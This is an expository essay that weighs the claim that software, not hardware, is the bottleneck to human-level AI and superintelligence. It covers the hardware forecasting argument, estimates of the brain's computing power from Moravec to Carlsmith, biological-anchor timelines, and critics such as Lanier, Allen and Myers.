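# Software as the Bottleneck to Superintelligence

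## The claim and the argument it opposes

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have long reasoned from the price of computing. Chips get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can estimate how much calculation a human brain does, extend the price curve until a machine of that power costs little, and read off a date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set this reasoning out as two premises and a conclusion:

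1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap.
2. Once such power is cheap, people will probably write the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within about two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same work, Sandberg (2010) called this the "hardware argument" and gave it looser dates, with cheap human-level processors by, say, 2040 and human-level AI within thirty years of that. The exact years matter less than the argument's form, which sets a date for the hardware and a limit on how long human-level AI will take after that.

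Proponents of the software-bottleneck claim reject premise 2. They may accept that the hardware will come, but not that the software will follow within any known time, so they expect the search for software to determine when machine intelligence arrives. Sandberg himself found premise 1 "pretty plausible" and reported that critics, including Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers, usually attack premise 2. Chalmers gave the plainest statement of the claim in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought the history of AI showed software to be the biggest obstacle, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and concluded that extrapolating hardware was a poor guide to dates. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it better than even odds before 2100.

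### The terms

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out. "Software" here is a broader term for everything that turns computing power into ability: a model's architecture (how its parts connect), the training method, the use of data, and the programs around the finished model.

Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure total calculation, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "compute" more broadly to include software and infrastructure, which would blur the distinction between compute and software here.

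Modern AI systems use compute for training and for inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on data until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, and using more compute at this stage can improve the answers. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more training compute reduces inference compute roughly tenfold. So whether there is enough hardware to make a mind is a separate question from whether there is enough to run it.

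Premise 1 relies on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom wrote that it was unclear exactly what the law said, and proposed reading it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He used doubling times of 12 and 18 months, but growth by that measure now looks slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in FLOP per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, or a doubling roughly every two years and eight months. Over a decade, that rate multiplies computing power per dollar about fourteenfold, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubled every year. The largest AI projects have increased their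 computing power faster than this by spending more money.

Superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's definition is similar and allows the system to be a digital computer, a network of computers, or "cultured cortical tissue". Living neural tissue used in this way is called bioware. The software-bottleneck claim applies to bioware too, because a dish with enough neurons may still lack the structure or training that makes a mind. The 2010 form of the hardware argument reaches only human-level AI. Extending it to superintelligence requires the premise, stated in Sandberg's post, that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems.

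### Where the disagreement comes from

The idea that programming would be the hard part is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked what a computer would need to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, and concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that size, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it. This proposal supports the software side less clearly than the famous sentence does, because a program that learns replaces some of the programming with computation.

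John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held a stronger view. In his general introduction to the field, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When people beat computers at a task, or computers needed a great deal of calculation to keep up, he took this to show that the programmers did not understand the mental mechanisms involved. For example, chess programs played at grandmaster level, but they used huge amounts of calculation in place of a human player's understanding. He added that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. McCarthy offered no estimate to support his remark about old computers, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it without first having the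 program.

Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, held parts of both positions. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) dated the event from the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought it likely that devising the software would be "a tricky process", full of false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Shulman and Sandberg still count him among the proponents of the hardware argument, which seems right. Expecting software to lag is compatible with that argument, since Premise 2 already allows for two decades of delay. Believers in the bottleneck think that the lag has no known upper limit, or that it will be long enough to outweigh any prediction from the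 chip trend.

The main proponent of the opposite view is Hans Moravec, a roboticist and student of McCarthy's. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding the laboratory's mainframe far too weak for even simple stereo vision in real time. McCarthy was saying at the time, half in jest, that the field needed a few Newtons and Einsteins, but Moravec concluded that it needed more powerful computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would have brain-scale power in the 2020s.

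The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processor speed limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen areas where they thought the main constraint was a lack of encoded knowledge, which a faster chip might not relieve. If Hanson was right, Moravec had based his trend on the cases most likely to show it.

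Moravec's reply in the same exchange contains the most concrete defence of premise 2 among these early sources. He argued that biological evolution reached natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress. A feasible amount of trial and error should therefore be enough, and cheap computers lower the cost of each trial. In a small model he added, a thousand researchers each have an ordinary workstation that doubles in power every year and becomes powerful enough for full AI in year 20. If all but ten were dismissed and the savings spent on supercomputers, the remaining researchers would have that power in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. He conceded that if someone gave a few researchers brain-scale computing overnight,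 "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but maintained that in the circumstances of 1998 computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Hanson answered that the model was only a start. It left out how many trials success would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depends on people and machines. The gap is serious because, without these details, nothing limits the wait in premise 2 to two decades.

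### Three versions of the claim

"Software is the bottleneck" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

In its mildest form, the claim is that hardware is never sufficient by itself, which nobody disputes. Even Bostrom's 1998 paper, a thoroughly hardware-based forecast, contains the sentence "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware." The claim only becomes interesting when it means that no known method would reach human-level ability on any machine, however large. It would count against this stronger claim if someone reached that level with a known method by changing only the amount of compute, because the system would still need software but would not have needed a new idea.

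A stronger meaning is that sufficient hardware arrives first and the date then depends on the software. This timing claim is the one that directly contradicts premise 2, and it is what Chalmers and McCarthy had in mind. In principle, it could be tested cleanly once the first human-level program exists, by working out how old a computer could have produced it. If a machine from twenty years earlier could have done so, missing ideas caused the delay. If the program strains the largest machines of its day, and smaller machines give much worse results, hardware set the date. The answer may differ for training and inference, since a model that runs on an old computer may have needed a new data centre to train it. The test can also mislead, because researchers might find an efficient program only after years of experiments on large machines. The program would then make the old hardware look sufficient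 when in practice it was not. Until a human-level program exists, the evidence is only indirect. Long periods in which compute grows but ability does not improve support the timing claim, and ability that rises in step with compute counts against it.

The remaining meaning is that software contributes more than hardware to each step of progress. Researchers can measure this one now, and a series of measurements in which compute takes the larger share would count against it. Results so far are mixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the falling price of a given level of AI performance in 2024 and 2025. It used models whose weights anyone can download, because competition leaves their sellers little room for high margins. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, it found that the price still fell by a factor of about three each year, much faster than hardware prices did. The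 paper attributes this remaining fall to better algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time AI models save people on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It found that growth in training compute accounted for about 56% of the yearly improvement and algorithmic progress for 44%. The 44% may overstate the contribution of algorithms, since it is a residual that also includes users getting better at using the models.

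Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "hardware". The price study compares algorithmic progress with cheaper chips, while the productivity study compares it with the growth of all training compute, about sixfold a year in its sample. Chips improve by only 1.3 times a year, so most of that growth has to come from buying more chips or running them for longer. Algorithms may well be improving faster than chips but growing more slowly than compute budgets.

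Neither result settles the timing claim. Software could account for less than half of every measured gain and still be the last missing requirement for superintelligence. It could also account for most of every gain but improve so regularly that a forecast based only on chips would still be roughly right.

### Effective compute

Comparisons of this kind usually rest on a simple identity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

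Algorithmic efficiency is performance per FLOP relative to some reference year. If this year's method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, and each FLOP is now equivalent to three of last year's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency in training by a factor of about 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, compute supplies about 58% of this growth and algorithms about 42%.

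The identity is fine as bookkeeping, but treating its two factors as separate causes is misleading, because it assumes that a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor on any machine. Suppose a new architecture halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it twentyfold for a very large one. A laboratory that adopts the architecture and then only builds larger machines will record rising algorithmic efficiency year after year, even though it has made no further improvements to its algorithms.

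Something like this seems to have happened. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times in language models and found that 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other, much smaller, was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. The paper suggests that growing compute budgets, more than a steady flow of discoveries, may have driven the measured rate of algorithmic progress. More compute could not have replaced the invention of the transformer, but most of the invention's benefit appeared only as compute grew, so a split such as 58 to 42 depends on the scale at which one measures efficiency.

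## How much computing power a mind needs, and whether it exists

The hardware argument and the claim that sufficient hardware will arrive before the software both depend on an estimate of the brain's processing power. Forecasters have mostly estimated it either by taking the computing power needed to do the job of a piece of nervous tissue that a computer can already match and scaling up to the whole brain, or by counting the brain's connections and assigning some amount of calculation to each signal.

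### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
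3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, it was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement adds little support to his estimate.

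Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, scaled the same retina figure by mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons) and energy use, and got whole-brain estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

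The retina figure is also in doubt. Moravec counted edge and motion detection, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changing light. Carlsmith calculated the compute used by two neural networks trained to predict the signals of individual retinal cells, and got 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole retina. That is at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and scaling it up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He gave this estimate little weight, partly because the networks may be far larger than necessary. Image classifiers of the time could process larger pictures with about as much compute.

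Moravec's low hardware estimate also assumes a good deal of very efficient software. It allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, so it relies on programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom pointed out that unless researchers can build such programs without first building a whole brain, the saving in computing power will come only after they already have human-level AI.

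### Counting connections

For his upper figure, Bostrom assumed that software would simulate every neuron. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had also given an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality.

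These counts roughly agree, but they are not independent because they share one method. Carlsmith pointed out that if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide. He also thought many of them assumed too high a firing rate for neurons. If neurons fire once per second instead of 100 times, Bostrom's estimate drops to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts for his review, which he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. He put most weight on a more careful version of the synapse count. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. The upper end leaves room for learning and for more complicated behaviour inside neurons. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

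Carlsmith also considered a physical limit, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace each operation, then matching the brain takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, but he found related arguments about the brain's energy use persuasive.

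He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, although people often quote 10¹⁵ as "the brain's computing power". He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

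The estimates also depend on neuroscience, and neuroscientists do not yet know what most of the brain's circuits do. Carlsmith described a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers fully understand. The methods revealed structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processed information.

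### The forecasts and what happened

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all used their figures to estimate dates. In the table, one instruction or "operation" counts as roughly one FLOP, as is usual in such comparisons.

| Forecast | Speed needed | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | by about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Bostrom, supercomputer, low figure | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
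| Bostrom, supercomputer, high figure | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Summit, 2018 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2010 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Moravec, home computer | 10¹⁴ | before 2030 | roughly met by graphics cards since 2022 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2020 | missed by a wide margin |

The supercomputer forecasts did well, but Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 machine that could do 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 2020 clearly failed. That year Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that Carlsmith priced at about $10,000, did about 10¹⁴, so it was 200 times too slow at ten times the price. Moravec's target was only about 10¹⁴, with a deadline of 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, comes close to that speed at about 8 × 10¹³.

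In the early 1970s Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a machine that powerful in about ten years. He later raised his estimate a hundredfold, but the price of computing fell fast enough that he still expected a cheap version by about 2030.

Speeds quoted for different kinds of machine are not directly comparable, because they are measured at different numerical precisions. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while makers of AI chips usually quote speeds for 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was among the first single chips to do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure, but only with 16-bit numbers. At 64 bits it does less than a tenth of that. The lower precision is probably fairer for comparisons with the brain, since neurons are noisy and Moravec counted only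 one byte (8 bits) of memory per synapse.

### How fast hardware is growing

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, a little faster than the factor of 1.3 given earlier. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. Together, these trends have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold each year.

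On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about 20 to 30% of that fourfold annual growth, depending on which price trend one uses. Nearly all the rest comes from spending, which cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for long, since ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. At fourfold annual growth, training compute rises a thousandfold in five years, but the same increase would take 17 to 26 years if budgets stopped growing. The original hardware argument relied on the price trend alone, so AI companies reached today's level of compute much earlier than anyone could have predicted from that argument.

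### Running a mind and finding one

All the speeds given so far are for running a mind that already exists. Training one takes far more compute, because the system has to run many times. One image classifier that Carlsmith cited needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. He described training as a way of turning computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

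Finding a program by training also takes computing power, which blurs the line between hardware and software in the original argument. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, it was fast enough to run a brain, if Moravec was right. But it would have had to run continuously for about twelve years to do as much calculation as that brain does in thirty. At Carlsmith's central figure, it would have needed more than a century. Saying the hardware was ready in 2005 therefore means only that the machine could have run the right program if someone had supplied it. It could hardly have helped anyone find that program by training.

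### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to ask how much compute the search might take. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", she compared the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with several quantities from biology.

Cotra's smallest anchor is the computation in one human lifetime. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about thirty years does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Her largest anchor is the whole of evolution since the first animals with neurons. She estimated that the nervous systems alive at any one time together did about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplied this by about 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to anchors between these extremes. For these, she assumed a neural network that uses about as much compute as a brain when it runs, and estimated from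 machine-learning results how much training it would need. Combining the anchors with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, she got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the method could not work. He argued that an engineered system may use its resources completely differently from a brain, so we cannot infer how much engineers will need from how much nature used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the compute required depends on what researchers know and falls as they learn more. He also expected the decisive method to be one that nobody had yet invented, so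 its compute needs could not be calculated from existing methods.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If blind selection found human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers should not need more. Compute also differs from wattage because neural networks have tended to improve when researchers gave them more compute.

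Karnofsky's reply seems right about the upper limit, though the limit is less firm than it looks, because Cotra's evolution figure counts only the computation inside nervous systems. A computer that repeated the search would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. The largest published training runs use less than 1/10¹⁴ of the compute in Cotra's figure, a gap that would take about 24 years to close even if training compute grew fourfold every year. Yudkowsky's objection holds up well for the range between one lifetime and all of evolution. If the compute required depends on the methods available, no fixed amount of hardware counts as "sufficient", and premise 1 of the hardware argument cannot be separated from premise 2.

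### One lifetime of compute

The lifetime anchor is now small enough to compare with real systems. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI has published an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times as much computation as the brain does in thirty years. The next table repeats this comparison for both ends of Carlsmith's range. Its last column shows roughly when the largest training runs would have passed each thirty-year total, counting back from 2025 and assuming fourfold growth a year.

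| Brain speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 compared with this | Mark passed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times more | 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times more | 2021 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times more | 2024 |

On every estimate in this range, AI developers have already used more compute to train a single model than a person's brain uses in growing up and learning a profession, yet nobody has built a superintelligence with it. This partly supports the claim that software is the bottleneck. If the estimates are right, the brain learns far more from each FLOP than current training methods do, and developers already have enough compute to train a model with an algorithm as good as the brain's.

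But the dates in the last column support neither side. Premise 2 allows about two decades between cheap brain-scale computing and human-level AI. On this measure, the largest training runs passed brain scale less than ten years ago, and they were expensive. Supporters of the hardware argument can also point out that AI systems became much more capable in those years, as Moravec would have expected. And if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely but did not rule out, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP. Grok 4's training would then fall short by a factor of 2,000, and hardware could still be the main obstacle.

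### What the FLOP count leaves out

A computer also has to store a mind and move its data. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. He noted that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and Bostrom used the same ratio to argue that speed would be the constraint. AI chips no longer follow that pattern. An H100 has ten times the speed that Moravec thought a brain needed, but only 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold his 100 terabytes.

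Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data, may be a tighter limit. The H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a brain-like program fetched a byte for each signal and then did the 1 to 100 operations that Carlsmith estimated, the chip would be idle most of the time. AI companies reduce this problem by using the same stored numbers to answer many requests at once. That would not help much with a population of minds if each mind's connections changed separately as it learned. Spreading one mind over a thousand chips would also require sending signals between chips, over links slower than each chip's memory. Carlsmith mentioned a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every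 time step.

The lifetime figure has a different gap, because it counts only computation after birth. A baby's brain starts with a structure that evolved, while a neural network's connections start out largely random. Bostrom acknowledged that human-level AI could be unexpectedly hard if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring. He thought this unlikely because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is so adaptable. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections one by one. These facts suggest that the starting structure has a short description, but a short description can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions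 of years to find this one, and the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP excludes that search.

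## Why software might not follow hardware

According to Premise 2 of the hardware argument, programmers will turn cheap brain-scale computing into human-level AI within about two decades. Critics have argued that large programs become too fragile, that nobody understands minds well enough to write one, that there are too many wrong programs to find the right one, and that adding people and machines cannot make the necessary ideas come sooner. Most of these critics were thinking of programs that people write line by line. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, in which people write only a fairly short program to train a neural network. Some of the critics' arguments are much stronger than others when applied to machine learning.

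### Programs that slow down and break

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that as computers get faster, programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the gains. He called this a "reverse Moore's Law". His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Around 1990 the job took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop with a much bigger disk, it ran overnight.

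Lanier gave several causes. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Programmers in a hurry built on old code, and the mismatches between old and new pieces multiplied. Most software was also brittle, so a small error could stop it completely ("Software breaks before it bends"). The work a program has to do also often grows faster than the size of the problem it is solving. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

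How much faster hardware helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet exact simulation in chemistry is still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons (Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*). A trillion times more computing allows a problem a million times larger if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only about forty more particles if the work doubles with each particle added.

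Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, had made a similar complaint in his 1995 article "A Plea for Lean Software". Wirth's law holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He blamed hardware fast enough to hide waste, and customers who could not tell essential features from optional ones. To prove that programmers could do better, he helped build Oberon, an operating system that needed only a fraction of the usual memory and processing power. Oberon suggests that programmers could have avoided at least some of the bloat, which Lanier suspected might be intrinsic to software.

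In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulty of programming into accidental and essential parts. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as slow machines or awkward languages, while essential difficulty comes from the ideas a program has to get right whatever the tools. Faster hardware mainly reduces the accidental part. If that part is half the work, removing all of it only doubles a programmer's output, and a tenfold gain is possible only if it is at least nine tenths of the work. For a program with human-level intelligence, the essential part includes knowing what a mind has to compute, which faster hardware does not provide.

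In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier that complex software need not be fragile, and gave automatic aircraft landing as an example. He thought programs seemed slow because users kept demanding more from them. He also noted that a speech-recognition package with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while a much more accurate one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2001. But some of that improvement must have come from faster chips, so the comparison does not isolate software. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and computing power per dollar every year. Over thirty years, those rates multiply productivity by 32 and computing power per dollar by about a billion, so Kurzweil in effect concedes much of Lanier's complaint.

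Kurzweil's better reply was that programmers could avoid writing much of the software. In his field, pattern recognition, engineers used neural networks and other self-organising methods, which could behave in complex ways that their designers had not predicted. He did not think these methods were a shortcut, but they could make a system more complex without making it as brittle as a set of hand-written rules.

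Machine learning has largely proved him right. For example, nanoGPT, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. Those lines contain no grammar rules or facts about the world. The model learns both from text and stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand. Engineers can often round those numbers coarsely with little loss of ability, whereas a single wrong character can stop an ordinary program from running.

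Learning can also avoid some of the heavy computation in Naam's example. He listed protein folding among the problems that had stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy by learning from known structures, without simulating every atom exactly. It needed a new network design and well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, so faster chips alone would not have been enough.

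Lanier considered whether a neural network might grow with Moore's law until it could rewrite its own operating system. He objected that, in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change much. For example, germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Large networks are a strong counterexample. With different data, nearly the same training code can produce a network that translates French or one that writes software.

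Learned systems are brittle in their own way. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. This is a serious problem where reliability matters, but larger networks have become more capable despite it, so brittleness is a weak reason to expect intelligence to lag behind hardware. Brooks's point applies more narrowly to learned systems, where people still have to choose the learning method, the data and the goal.

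### Understanding the brain

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that anyone would understand intelligence well enough to program it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. They argued that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". Their example was the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They also thought that major insights came at irregular intervals, so nobody could extrapolate them like chip speeds.

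AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, described Allen and Greaves's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* as covering three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to be too slow, but AI Impacts replied that they gave too little evidence to judge this. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, a forecaster needs some measure of both the rate of progress and the remaining work to rule out the software arriving by a particular date.

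In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the writer Lincoln Cannon argued that understanding is unnecessary because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. His reply depends on brain scanning, and Allen and Greaves had already objected that a scan is of little use without a good account of how the scanned parts behave.

Machine learning supports Cannon's conclusion better than scanning does. Engineers cannot yet explain in detail how a large language model produces most of its answers, but they can build one because training requires a way to measure errors, not a theory of the finished model. The complexity brake is therefore wrong if it means that people must understand cognition before they can create software with advanced abilities. It could still apply to research on learning methods if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

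Kurzweil also expected brain science to supply much of the software. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil predicted detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He expected sufficient hardware in 2020 and the software around 2030, a lag of only about ten years. Detailed models of brain regions have contributed very little to today's language models. Even if the software does arrive around 2030, it probably won't come from modelling the brain, the route he gave most attention to.

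### How much the genome can specify

Kurzweil had a separate argument against the idea that a mind's software must be hopelessly complex. The instructions for growing a brain have to fit in the genome, and the genome is fairly small. Human DNA has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, and each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 million bytes

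The DNA sequence contains at most 750 million bytes of inherited instructions, for the whole body as well as the brain. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million. In 2001 he thought only 23 million would remain after removing repetition. When he used the argument against Allen and Greaves, in a passage that Science 2.0 quoted, he put the compressed figure at 50 million. He had earlier assigned about half of that to the brain and converted that half into a million lines of code.

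The science writer at Science 2.0 objected that a repeated sequence may still be important. That is a reasonable doubt about the compressed figures, but the argument also works with the uncompressed genome. A list of the brain's wiring would record which of 10¹¹ neurons each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads to. At about 37 bits per synapse, it would fill about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a plan of the finished one.

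The biologist PZ Myers replied that Kurzweil had mistaken these rules for the design itself. On Freethought Blogs, he described the genome as a set of molecular tools whose conditional logic makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers added that a small amount of initial information can start a process in which later interactions keep adding more. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) similarly objected that the genome's program depends on input from the environment, including the rest of the body. Basic systems in the brain organise themselves in response to sensation and use.

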